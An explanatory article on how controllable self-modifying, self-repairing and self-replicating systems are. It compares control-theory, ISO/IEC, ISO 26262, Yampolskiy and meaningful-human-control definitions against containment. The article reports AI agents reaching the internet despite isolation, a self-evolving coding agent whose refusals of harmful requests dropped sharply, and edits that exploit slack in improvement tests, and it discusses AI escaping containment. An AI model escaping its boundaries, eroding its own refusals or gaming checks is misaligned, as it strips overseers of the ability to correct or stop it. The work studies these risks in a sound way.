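# Controllability of AI systems that modify, repair or replicate themselves: definitions and human override

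## What are self-repairing, self-improving and self-replicating systems?

People maintain, upgrade and build most machines, but some machines can do part of this work themselves. They can restore their own function after damage, rewrite the programs that run them, or build working copies of themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the 1940s, and participants in a 1980 NASA summer study sketched a lunar factory that would build more factories. Much of the current interest comes from artificial intelligence (AI), where programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now keep notes on past tasks, write their own tools and sometimes generate the data for their own training.

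These abilities are attractive where people cannot easily go or cannot keep up with maintenance. They also complicate control, because a machine may have changed since it was last inspected.

### Four abilities

Engineers have no settled vocabulary for these abilities. *Self-X Characterization of Autonomous Systems* (Miadowicz, Maldonado Quinto and Felderer, 2024) identified 33 "self-" capabilities in 15 papers and found that authors used different words for the same thing. Four terms matter for control.

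*Self-repair* means that a system restores its own function without changing what its designers meant it to do. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes a physical example, robot modules called Truss Links that join into triangles, stars and larger frames. After an impact knocked a frame apart, the modules could reassemble into the old shape, although an operator steered all the physical experiments from a keyboard. The software counterpart is autonomic computing, which Paul Horn of IBM proposed in 2001 because computer infrastructure was becoming too complex for people to manage by hand. Miadowicz and colleagues report the usual definition of a self-healing system as one that detects a faulty component, diagnoses the problem and recovers from the failure.

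*Self-modification* is the broader term. A system modifies itself when it changes its own program, parameters or structure, for better or worse. An assembly line that alters its own speed when danger arises changes a parameter, and a machine that replaces one of its own components with another changes its structure. Nivel and Thórisson (*Self-Programming*, 2009) built Ikon Flux, a software architecture in which programs take other programs as input and produce or rewrite them. They contrasted it with ordinary machines, which are "meant not to change". Their example was a Mars rover whose camera picks up an alien. An ordinary rover would carry on until engineers on Earth noticed the alien and uploaded new software, whereas a self-programming rover would ideally write itself a new mission. Nivel and Thórisson wanted the rewriting to remain observable and controllable, and they kept some code,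 such as hardware drivers, out of reach of the programs that do the rewriting.

*Self-improvement* is self-modification that raises the system's performance on some measure. By this definition, a coding system that gets better at programming has improved itself, even though it can also get worse at refusing dangerous requests. The physical example again comes from *Robot Metabolism*, whose machines grow and become more capable by absorbing parts from their surroundings and from other machines. For software, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes Absolute-Zero, a training method in which a single language model alternates between setting itself coding tasks and solving them. Self-improvement becomes *recursive* when the improved system makes the next improvement. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls fully autonomous self-evolution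 an aspiration and not yet the norm.

*Self-replication* means that a system makes a separate working copy of itself, and that the copy can copy itself in turn. *Feasibility*, the engineering section of NASA's 1980 study, mentions self-copying computer programs in many programming languages, and simple physical replicators that Jacobson, Morowitz and Penrose devised in the late 1950s, which worked only in highly specialised environments. The study also proposed a demonstration in which a robot arm would assemble a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts, load a copy of its operating program into the duplicate and switch it on. The duplicate would then have to build a third arm in the same way. NASA's team called this second step the Fertility Test. It was needed to show that the copy could also replicate, since the first step alone would show only that the first arm could manufacture robot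 arms.

A modified version and a copy are both *successors* of the system that produced them. The important difference for whoever approves the system is whether the successor still has the approved design.

### NASA's five classes of behaviour

*Replicating Systems Concepts*, the chapter that introduces the NASA team's plan, starts from the cost and danger of sending construction workers to the Moon. A factory there would eventually exhaust the local minerals, wear out or become obsolete, and each replacement would need another crew. The team therefore proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" that would develop into a factory, which could then build more factories.

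To describe what such a system does, the team began with a "unit machine", the smallest system that performs a desired function and cannot be divided further without losing it. The team listed five kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the machine does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Turns useful input into useful output | Nothing in the machine |
| Replication | Manufactures a complete physical copy of itself | The number of machines |
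| Growth | Adds to its own mass and keeps the original design | The size of the machine |
| Evolution | Adds, removes or alters subunits, so that its structure or function becomes more complex | The design |
| Repair | Rebuilds, rearranges or replaces existing subunits | The condition of the machine |

Only evolution changes the factory's design. An engineer who approved the original could therefore let it produce, grow, repair itself and replicate without examining a new design, though they might well worry about how many factories there would be.

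The scheme fits heavy machinery better than software. NASA's team defined repair as any operation of a machine on itself that leaves the number of machines, their designed mass and their complexity unchanged. A program has no mass, and changing one line can reverse what it does without changing its complexity, so that change would count as repair under NASA's definition. Software therefore needs a test based on function. An operation is a repair if the system afterwards does what its designers meant it to do, and a modification if it does something else.

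Replication and evolution can also happen in one step. The NASA team expected that later factories need not be exact copies, and that people could improve, reorganise or enlarge them through remote design and control. Von Neumann had already shown how design changes could arise without human involvement.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

A machine that builds copies of itself seems impossible at first. It needs a plan to work from, and a complete plan would have to include itself, then include itself again within that copy, and so on without end. It also seems intuitive that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, so each generation would be cruder than the last.

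In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of 1948, von Neumann removed both obstacles with a thought experiment. His machine sits in a reservoir where elementary parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers. It has four components:

1. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
2. The copier, B, duplicates any description it receives.
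3. The controller, C, runs the other two in order. It has A build the machine in the description, then has B copy the description, and finally inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
4. The description covers A, B and C together.

With that description inside it, the machine builds a second A, B and C and equips them with a second description, so the offspring can do everything the parent could. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004), puts the scheme in one line. If f(X) stands for the description of X, the whole replicator is

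(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C),

and its output is another (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C).

The constructor carries out the instructions in the description, while the copier duplicates its marks one by one without interpreting them. This prevents an endless regress, because the description gets into the offspring by copying and so never has to describe itself. Von Neumann also noted that the machine A + B + C is complete before anyone writes its description, and that attaching the description doesn't change the machine. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler machines, but that above that level a machine can build one as complex as itself or more so, because the complexity of the product comes from the description.

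The same arrangement lets errors pass from one generation to the next. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, so it copies any flaws too. Von Neumann compared these flaws to genetic mutations. Most would be lethal, meaning that the offspring would not work and the line would end. But the description may also cover an additional product, F, that the machine builds alongside its offspring. If an error changes F to F′ in the description, the machine can still reproduce, and every later machine in the line builds F′ instead of F.

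In *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, Rocha (2025) explains that a machine's offspring inherit changes to its description but not changes to its working parts. In his version of the scheme, when an error enters the parent's description, the parent's own parts still follow the old plan, and its offspring is the first machine built to the altered one. An inspector who examined only the parent's working parts would therefore miss the error.

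Rocha argues that von Neumann was looking for this kind of inheritance because he wanted to know how machines could become more complex over generations, as living things have. Copying alone is easy, and growing crystals do it, but to become more complex, machines must also be able to inherit changes. They can inherit harmful changes in the same way as useful ones.

### The levels at which an AI system can change

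Lasting changes can occur in several parts of current AI systems. The central part is a model, whose behaviour depends on its *weights*, the many numerical values that training sets. An *agent* is a model with a program that lets it act, for instance by running code or searching the web.

Gao and colleagues write an agent as Π, a bundle of its architecture, its models, their context (prompts and memory) and their tools. Self-evolution is then a function that takes the agent, the record τ of what it did on a task and the feedback r that it received, and returns an altered agent:

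f(Π, τ, r) = Π′.

Π′ takes on the next task, and the function is applied again. The survey counts a change only if it comes from the agent's own experience and persists, which excludes an agent that merely follows an instruction for the length of a conversation.

An AI system can modify itself at three levels. The deepest is its weights, which Absolute-Zero changes by training the model on tasks the model itself creates. The next is the surrounding program and its tools. An agent may write a small piece of software during one task and keep it for the next, fetch code from a public repository, or change the order in which several models pass work to one another. The third is stored memory, where the agent saves notes on what succeeded and failed and reads them when a similar task comes up.

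Training a successor model is a separate case because the existing system can stay unchanged while it contributes code, data or research to a new model with its own weights. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Some of that code presumably goes into building later versions of Claude. Human work is still necessary, and Anthropic described reviewing AI-written code as a new bottleneck.

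Software also lacks a protection that von Neumann's machine had. Copies of his machine did not inherit changes to its body, but duplicating an agent's weights, tools and memory files gives the copy everything the original had picked up since its release, including mistakes.

### The tested version and the version in use

Testing and approval apply to one version of a system. Shao and colleagues observe that much research on AI safety also evaluates a "static snapshot" of a model, and one of their experiments shows how quickly a snapshot can go out of date. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large language model, worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down strategies based on its experience. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests in a test of requests for harmful code. When it was given its own strategies, it refused 54.4%. This is one agent on one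 test, and the size of the drop may not carry over to others. But the model's weights had not changed, so a certificate for the model would still have been accurate, even though it would have provided little information about how the agent now behaved.

Self-repair causes evaluators the least trouble, provided that it restores the original function. Self-modification leaves them with results for a version that is no longer running. Replication increases the number of systems they must evaluate. In one of NASA's growth plans, each factory builds three others, so 40 are operating after three generations. If all are exact copies, inspecting one provides information about all 40. Once some have altered descriptions or have continued to change on their own, inspecting one may reveal little about the other 39.

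Someone must be able to notice when such a system changes and act on it. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies, defines some of the relevant terms. A *controller* is an authorised human or other outside agent that observes a system and intervenes in it. A *safe state* is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and ISO/IEC class uncertain states as unsafe. A *human override* lets a person stop, correct or take over a running system against its current course. The planners of the lunar factory assumed that outsiders would have one "at any time".

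## What does it mean to call a system controllable?

Most people would call a system controllable if someone outside it can keep its behaviour within chosen bounds. Engineers, standards bodies and philosophers have tried to define the term more exactly, and whether a given machine counts as controllable can depend on whose definition is used. The differences matter most for a system that changes itself, because a single change can leave it meeting one definition but not another.

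An invented example makes the definitions easier to compare. A program runs a pump that fills or drains a water tank, and an operator can tell the program to pump faster or slower. The program can also change its own settings and switch valves in the pipework.

### Steering a system to a chosen state

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with steering systems through their inputs. It represents the state of a system at time t as a list of n numbers, x(t), and the controller's command as u(t). In a linear system, the next state is

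x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

The matrix A describes how the system changes without commands, and the matrix B describes how commands affect it. The system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of commands can take it from the first to the second.

Writing out the first few steps gives a test for this. If the system starts at zero, then x(1) = Bu(0), x(2) = ABu(0) + Bu(1), and x(3) = A²Bu(0) + ABu(1) + Bu(2). Every state that the controller can reach is therefore a combination of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on. Columns after A^(n−1)B add no new directions, by a result known as the Cayley–Hamilton theorem. A different starting point only shifts the outcome by a known amount. So the system is controllable exactly when the matrix

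[B, AB, ..., A^(n−1)B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions.

For the tank, let the first variable be the water level in centimetres above a mark, and the second the pumping rate in centimetres per minute. Every minute the level changes by the current rate, and the operator's command is added to the rate. With each inner bracket as a row of the matrix, this gives

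A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and B = [0, 1], where B is a column.

Multiplying gives AB = [1, 1]. The columns [0, 1] and [1, 1] point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the operator can control both variables. To raise the water by 5 cm and hold it there, the operator sends +5 followed by −5. The first command sets the rate to 5 cm per minute. Over the next minute the level rises by 5 cm, while the second command brings the rate back to zero.

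Now suppose the program modifies itself by switching a valve, so that the pump feeds a different tank. The level no longer depends on the pumping rate, and A becomes the identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. AB is now [0, 1], the same as B, so the rank falls to 1. If the operator sends +5 and −5 again, the rate goes up to 5 and back to zero, but the level stays where it was. The program accepts both commands and the pump carries them out, so an operator watching only the pumping rate would see nothing wrong. An engineer inspecting only the command channel would find B unchanged.

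The rank test can also miss a serious loss of control. If the valve diverts 99.9% of the water instead of all of it, the top right entry of A becomes 0.001 and the rank is still 2. But raising the level by 5 cm in two minutes now takes a first command of 5,000 instead of 5. No real pump could carry out that command, so the operator would have to wait far longer for the same result.

Copying causes a different problem. Suppose the program builds an identical tank and pump, run by a copy of itself, and both programs receive the same commands. The combined system has four variables, but its rank is still 2. The operator can raise both levels together but cannot change the difference between them. If one pump runs 1 cm per minute faster than the other, the operator cannot stop the levels from drifting apart at that rate. Separate command channels would solve this.

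The operator needs to know the current A and B to use the test. Using the old A would give rank 2 and wrongly suggest that the system is still controllable. If A changes at every step, a similar test uses products of the successive matrices, so the operator also has to know the future ones. An agent built on a language model isn't a linear system, and nobody has a short list of its state variables, so for such agents the rank test illustrates the problem but isn't a practical check.

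A system that repairs and adjusts itself is not necessarily less controllable because it is more autonomous. *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve those goals under those uncertainties without external intervention. The level of autonomy is the measure of the set of goals multiplied by the measure of the set of uncertainties. The uncertainties include the system's own condition, such as the age of a car or a cold engine, so self-repair should raise the level. But this level reflects how much intervention a system needs, while the rank test concerns how much it permits. A tank that mends its own leaks needs less attention, and its operator may be able to control it just as well as before.

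### Intervening in a running system

ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard for AI, *Information technology* (2022), defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. Under this definition, an AI system does not control itself. ISO/IEC therefore treat a controllable AI system as two systems in one. The first does the AI work, and the second provides the control and counts as an external agent. A self-modifying program may be able to rewrite both, in which case the second system is not really external.

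To be controllable, a system must represent its states to the controller in a way that makes control possible, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

On a loose reading, the tank with the diverted pump meets both conditions, because it displays its pumping rate and changes the rate on command. ISO/IEC have further requirements that could expose the fault. Under these requirements, designers should identify the target states that the system must be able to reach, and testers should check the transitions to them. Control is effective only if it works as intended, with acceptable side effects. The result therefore depends on which targets the designers listed before the system changed itself. The diverted tank would fail if they had listed "water level 5 cm higher", but it would pass if they had listed only pumping rates.

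Two other terms from the specification help describe how self-modification affects control. A *control point* is a part of the interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch, a function or a receiver for signals. The *span of control* is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. When the tank has one pump, the span for stopping the water is that pump's off switch. If the program brings a second pump into use, the span has to include a switch for that pump too, and there may not be one. Similarly, when an agent writes its own tools, each new tool may need a control point that nobody planned.

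In a *transfer of control*, one agent releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The transfer does not by itself steer the system. A night operator who takes over the tank has all the day operator's switches but may not know that the pump now feeds another tank.

The *cost of control* covers the time, energy, materials and other resources used for control, along with its effects on the surroundings. It includes the extra pumping that the rank test missed when the valve diverted 99.9% of the water. The operator could still raise the level, but had to pump about a thousand times as much.

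An *out of control state* is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. ISO/IEC give communication interruption, system defection, resource limitation and security as possible reasons. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning. The diverted tank can listen for and execute instructions, so it isn't out of control in this sense, even if the second tank is about to overflow.

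ISO/IEC also define an atomic operation as one that is guaranteed either to happen completely or not to happen at all. If a stop command arrives while a system is rewriting itself, and the rewrite is not atomic, the system may halt as an untested mixture of the old and new versions.

All of this assumes that designers know what states the system can be in. ISO/IEC recommend that each state be observable, last long enough for people to test it, and be reached through defined operations. They concede that for deep learning, the method behind today's language models, nobody can fully determine a model's possible outputs in advance, so "unidentified states can always exist". That applies even to a model that never changes. When a system modifies itself, the designers' list of states, already incomplete, also goes out of date.

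ISO/IEC separate safety from success, so good performance is no evidence that the unlisted states are safe. In their example, an AI system that wrongly predicts a borrower won't repay and blocks the loan has failed to operate as specified but hasn't entered an unsafe state. A system can also operate as specified and be unsafe. Self-improvement makes this second case more worrying, because performance may be rising at the time, so operators are less likely to look for a fault.

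If a change of state fails, ISO/IEC suggest returning the system to its original state, for example by resetting it. For a self-modifying system, this works only if someone has kept a copy of the approved version where the program cannot alter it. A reset also does not undo effects on the outside world, such as a flooded basement, and ISO/IEC warn that some side effects are irreversible.

Clause 7.2.2 of the specification, "Requirements on controllability of continuous learning systems", covers systems that go on learning while in use. Its text is not public. ISO/IEC sell the 34-page document for 159 Swiss francs, and the free preview ends in clause 6.1. The contents list shows that 7.2.2 and the next clause both begin on page 21, so the requirements take up less than a page, even though controllability is hardest to establish for these systems.

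ISO/IEC consider controllability important where an AI technique cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour. Being able to intervene then compensates for not being able to predict what the system will do. Others would define control by predictability and failure prevention, which gives prediction priority over intervention.

### Reacting in time

Even with a working switch, an operator may act too late to prevent harm. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability of the people involved, especially the driver, to avoid harm by reacting in time. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that engineers sort hazards into four classes by how likely a driver is to intervene successfully, from C0 (easiest to control) to C3 (hardest).

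Controllability in this sense depends on the person and the situation as well as the machine, so a self-modification can reduce it without changing the controls. Suppose a driver needs two seconds to notice a fault and brake, and the car normally leaves three seconds before a collision. If the car learns to follow other vehicles more closely and leaves only one second, the driver can't brake in time to avoid a crash, even though the pedal works perfectly. The car would still meet ISO/IEC's two conditions, because it shows its state and obeys the pedal.

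Speed matters for other AI systems too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists it with autonomy, scale and opacity as central to how AI systems affect control. A coding agent can finish a harmful change before its supervisor can review it, and any modification that makes the agent faster leaves the supervisor less time to intervene.

ISO 26262's controllability measure does not apply directly to the most automated vehicles, because no human operator takes part in the driving at Levels 4 and 5 of the driving automation scale set by SAE, an engineering society. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes extending controllability with a measure named "transferability", the vehicle's capability to manage a hazardous event without human intervention. The vehicle has to avoid harm within a limited time, as a human driver would.

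That may be a good measure of safety, but it is not controllability under the ISO/IEC definition, in which a system does not control itself. The measure is also weaker for vehicles that modify themselves, because they can change the capability that engineers measured, and there is no driver to compensate if it deteriorates.

### Following the words or the intention

A system can also receive a command in time, through a working channel, and respond in a way the speaker did not want. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

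- Under *explicit control*, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under *implicit control*, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
- Under *aligned control*, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom and pulls over at the first rest stop.
- Under *delegated control*, it doesn't wait for a command. It stops at a gym, because by its own estimate the passenger would benefit from a workout.

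Further down the list, the car relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own model of the passenger. Yampolskiy argues that people can give contradictory or malicious orders if they keep control, but are no longer in charge if the system decides. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety".

This argument is stronger against the two ends of the list than against the middle. Under implicit control, the passenger's decision stands and the car chooses only exactly where to stop, much as a taxi driver would. Yampolskiy's main concern, however, is what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself recursively, and he holds that partial safety is worthless when humanity's survival is at stake. He accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. One can use his four categories without accepting his claim that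 advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, which depends on separate impossibility arguments.

For human override, it matters most which kind of control applies to the stop command. A passenger who smells smoke may use the same words as one who wants a restroom. Under explicit or implicit control, the car stops and the passenger who smells smoke can get out, but under aligned control it may drive to a rest stop several miles away. A designer could sensibly use aligned control for most requests and implicit control for stopping.

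Self-modification could undo that arrangement without anyone deciding to. The car might log its journeys, learn that passengers who ask to stop usually want a restroom, and start responding to those requests by driving to a rest stop. It would still respond to every request, and passengers may like it better. A tester who tried an ordinary request would record an improvement, and only a test involving an emergency would show that passengers had lost their override.

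Yampolskiy also quotes a formal condition, due to Worley, that makes "aligned" more precise. Let X be a set of choices, and let U_H and U_M be the values that a human H and a machine M assign to them. M is aligned with H over X if, for all x and y in X,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_M(x) ≤ U_M(y).

The machine then never prefers the option that the human likes less, but this condition holds only over X. If the car acquires a new ability, such as locking its doors between stops, that choice is outside X and nobody has checked it. The car could rank it above everything the passenger wants and still be aligned over the old X.

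Few definitions of the control problem deal with successors directly. Of more than 30 published statements that Yampolskiy collected, one requires that when an AI builds successors, "it does so well". Another warns that an AI could face its own control problem if it switched on a more powerful AI.

### Acting on people's reasons

Some people have working controls and enough time to use them but don't really understand what they are controlling. The idea of *meaningful human control* arose from this concern in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. The principle was that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them.

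Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to turn the principle into design requirements. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects the outcome but has too little information to decide anything. Another person may have real influence but be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the system can do, like the tank operator who sends commands to a diverted pump.

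Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control their actions in the sense that matters for responsibility when two things are true: the mechanism that produces the action responds to reasons, and the mechanism is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people who act through machines, and propose two necessary conditions:

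- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

A system can stop tracking its designers' reasons while it gets better at its job. The coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment refused far fewer harmful requests once it had its own notes to read. Its designers presumably still wanted it to refuse, so it had become less responsive to their reasons.

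Tracing is harder to judge. If an engineer approves the tank program, and the program later diverts the pump and floods a basement, a complete log would connect the flood to the diversion and the diversion to the engineer who let the program switch valves. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that different kinds of legal responsibility require different degrees of control. Relatively simple causal control is enough for some, such as strict liability, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An engineer who could not have foreseen the diversion might have to pay for the damage without deserving blame for it. Tracing therefore requires, in addition to a log of changes, someone who understands what kinds of change the system can make and accepts responsibility for them, either in advance or one at a time.

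Neither condition requires an operator at the controls, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven believe that designers can and should combine high autonomy with human control. In principle, a system with no stop button could meet both conditions, though it would not meet ISO/IEC's definition. Even a perfect stop button would not ensure that a system tracks anyone's reasons. Meaningful human control is therefore a poor substitute for an override, but checking for it reveals failures that an override test would miss.

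Meaningful human control is difficult to apply. Liu and Xu report that it still has no universally accepted definition, that international humanitarian law does not include it, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Even the tracking condition is open to dispute, since a system's designers and deployers may have conflicting reasons.

Liu and Xu propose a practical rule: match the degree of human control to the risk. AI could have full autonomy over routine tasks such as data entry and basic customer support. For moderate risks, such as content moderation, it could propose decisions under human supervision. For surgery or weapons, it should only support a human decision-maker. They also insist that human decisions take effect. If a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must provide a way to change it, and people must act on the changed result.

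Sorting tasks by risk works as long as a system keeps to the tasks it had when someone classified it. A support agent that teaches itself to issue payments no longer belongs in the lowest-risk category, but it may still be classified there. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, similarly contrasts conventional automation, which follows fixed algorithms, with AI-based systems, whose behaviour may evolve. He also warns that generative AI can reduce meaningful human control as people come to see it as a collaborator rather than a tool and rely on it too much. Control can therefore weaken through changes in how people supervise a system, even if the system stays the same.

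### Checking again after a change

A change may require a new check under one definition but not another. If the tank program replaces a worn pump with an identical one, A and B stay the same, so the result of the earlier rank test still holds. But if the replacement takes ten minutes and nobody can stop the water in the meantime, the repair affects whether people can react in time.

Checking after every change is also impractical if the system changes faster than anyone can test it. The people responsible would then have to delay each change until they had tested it, or show beforehand that every change the system is allowed to make will leave it controllable.

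| Definition | What it measures | Must someone check it again after a self-modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Control theory's rank test | Whether commands can bring every state variable to any chosen value | Yes, if A, B or the number of variables has changed |
| ISO/IEC's controllability | Whether a controller can see the system's states and change them by instruction | Yes, if the states, the control points or the response to instructions may have changed; with deep learning, even the first check may have missed some states |
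| ISO 26262's controllability | Whether people can avoid harm by reacting in time | Yes, if the change affects how the system behaves in a hazard or how long people have to react; also when different people take over |
| Yampolskiy's four kinds of control | How far the system follows a command's wording, its intention or its own judgement | Yes, if the system may interpret commands differently or has gained new options |
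| Meaningful human control | Whether the system responds to people's reasons, and whether its actions trace back to a responsible person | Tracking: yes, whenever behaviour may have changed. Tracing: yes, unless a responsible person understood and accepted that kind of change beforehand |

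## Why judge control by predictability and failure prevention rather than containment?

Some engineers judge control over a machine that can change or copy itself by whether anyone can predict that it will behave acceptably and whether someone can stop it from failing. This test differs from containment, which people who worry about such machines often think of first.

In *Second of the Six Key Challenges*, part of a white paper on trustworthy AI, the chip designer Arm uses "controllability" to mean preventing failures and ensuring that outcomes are as intended, rather than the general ability to "control and contain" an AI system. Arm treats controllability as a specific risk of AI systems, and a greater one in systems that can repair, improve or replicate themselves.

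Arm doesn't spell out any conditions. The following wording is a reconstruction that makes the view exact enough to test. A system is controllable, for a stated period and a stated list of failures, if it meets two conditions:

- *Forecast*: someone can predict, with stated confidence, that the system will stay within stated bounds for the whole period, including through any changes it makes to itself.
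- *Prevention*: someone can block or interrupt each path to a listed failure before harm occurs.

For the program that runs a pump and a water tank, the forecast might be that the water will stay below the rim for the next 30 days, with 99% confidence, even if the program rewrites its own settings. The prevention condition would require something like a float switch that cuts the power when the water gets too high.

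Predictability alone is too weak a test because a system can fail predictably, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out. The forecast must therefore be that the system will stay within its bounds, and the prevention condition covers the 1% of cases in which a 99% forecast is wrong.

Few authors defend exactly this view. ISO/IEC share its aim of having an outside agent ensure that "the system behaves as expected and to prevent unwanted outcomes", but they define controllability as the ability to intervene, which is a means to that aim. Their definition of the verb "control" comes closer because it requires an expectation. To control a system is to compare its output with the expected output and correct any mismatch. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls predictability an essential precondition of control, which is a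 weaker claim than making it part of the definition.

Arm offers no argument for its definition. Its white paper covers only current AI development and excludes superintelligence, although the notes cite a 2021 journal article on why a superintelligence could not be contained. The definition therefore still needs a defence, especially for systems that change a great deal.

### Predicting properties instead of actions

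A capable AI system can be predictable in some ways even if nobody can predict exactly what it will do. For example, it's easy to predict that a chess program's moves will be legal if the program works by listing the legal moves and choosing one. Predicting every move of a strong program is much harder, because anyone who could do that could play as well as the program does.

Suppose the program improves itself by rewriting the part that chooses moves. Its play may change completely, but the prediction that it will play legally still holds, because every move available to it is legal. If it can also rewrite the part that lists the moves, the prediction no longer has any basis. A forecast about a self-modifying system can therefore survive many changes, provided that the predicted property depends on a part the system leaves alone. The property must also be one that people care about, since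 a program that always plays legally can still lose every game.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes between predicting a system's full behaviour and predicting an indicator such as safety or performance. Its main example is six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. System A's performance depends on how winding the road is, and system B's depends on the fog. The results of systems E and F follow no simple pattern, if any. An owner of system A could avoid most of its failures by keeping it off winding roads, while an owner of system E would have no such rule, despite the identical average.

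Self-modification can make such a rule useless without anyone noticing. If system A taught itself to handle bends but became worse in fog, its average might stay at 62.5%. The owner would keep avoiding winding roads, where the car now does well, and would send it out in fog.

The forecast condition also covers changes that the system has not made yet. One approach is to test every proposed change and limit the total chance of accepting a bad one. A test that wrongly passes 5% of useless changes sounds strict, but over 100 independent useless proposals the chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) therefore gives the whole sequence of changes a single error budget. If δₖ is the error allowed in test k, and the allowances satisfy

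δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + ... ≤ δ,

then the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ. With a total of 5%, for instance, the tests could receive 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on. Each new test is stricter than the last, so the system will also reject more changes that would have helped.

This is a real forecast about future versions, but it covers only improvement on a chosen measure, not harm. A test of coding skill alone could pass a change like the one that made Shao and colleagues' agent refuse fewer harmful requests. The evidence is also thin so far, since the demonstration on image recognition had only two attempts, one accepted and one rejected. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that proposes edits to the program around its own language model. By the paper's own account, the combination is not proved safe,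 because the agent may find edits that exploit the slack in the test, and each edit it adopts changes the conditions under which the agent is tested.

### Containment as a definition

Containment limits harm by restricting what a system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. If control meant containment, a system would count as controllable as long as it stayed inside its boundary.

Defining control as containment rewards designers for making a system useless. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that people could isolate an AI in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, but might then lose the benefits they built it for. If they left even a narrow channel for its answers, the AI might use it to manipulate them or escape. A self-improving system also needs openness because much of what it could learn from is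 outside the enclosure.

Defining control as containment also leaves out what a system does inside the boundary. A pump program with no network connection is well contained but can still flood the basement. The definition also makes control depend on a single event, a breach of the boundary. When supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached the internet during a test in 2026, containment had failed, but people might still have been able to stop them. If a program can copy itself, repairing the boundary after a breach does nothing about the copies already outside.

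Some machines are meant to spread. NASA's lunar factories would have failed at their task if they had stayed where they landed. Even if the containment boundary were drawn around the whole site, or around the Moon, 40 factories could do a lot of unwanted things within it. Planners would still need to predict how many factories there would be and what they would build.

Haider's main argument against containment is different, and relies partly on a theorem that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will cause harm. That theorem is at least as serious a problem for the forecast condition as for containment. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and full compliance with safety requirements, and considers both unattainable. Haider recommends accepting a small error rate and putting resources into detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour. This is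 compatible with making forecasts with stated confidence, but it doesn't support expecting certainty.

### What containment does better

A boundary can contain a system even if engineers can't predict what it will try to do, don't understand its plans, or don't know that it has changed. They do have to know that the boundary is strong enough, and this becomes harder to judge as the system gains abilities.

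Containment can also stop failures that nobody anticipated. *Trust in AI* (2024) reports a proposal to use "AI boxing", another name for containment, in case researchers wrongly believe that they have given an AI human values. A forecast based on the same mistaken belief would offer no protection. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also relies on monitoring and access control to reduce harm even if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

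Containment also gives the operator time. If the tank overflows at 20 litres a minute into a watertight basin that holds 600 litres, the operator has half an hour to find the fault before any water reaches the floor.

Someone who favours the forecast and prevention conditions can reply that containment is one preventive measure among several. This is a convincing description of engineering practice. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that counts as safe while it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. This arrangement both contains the aircraft and interrupts a path to failure.

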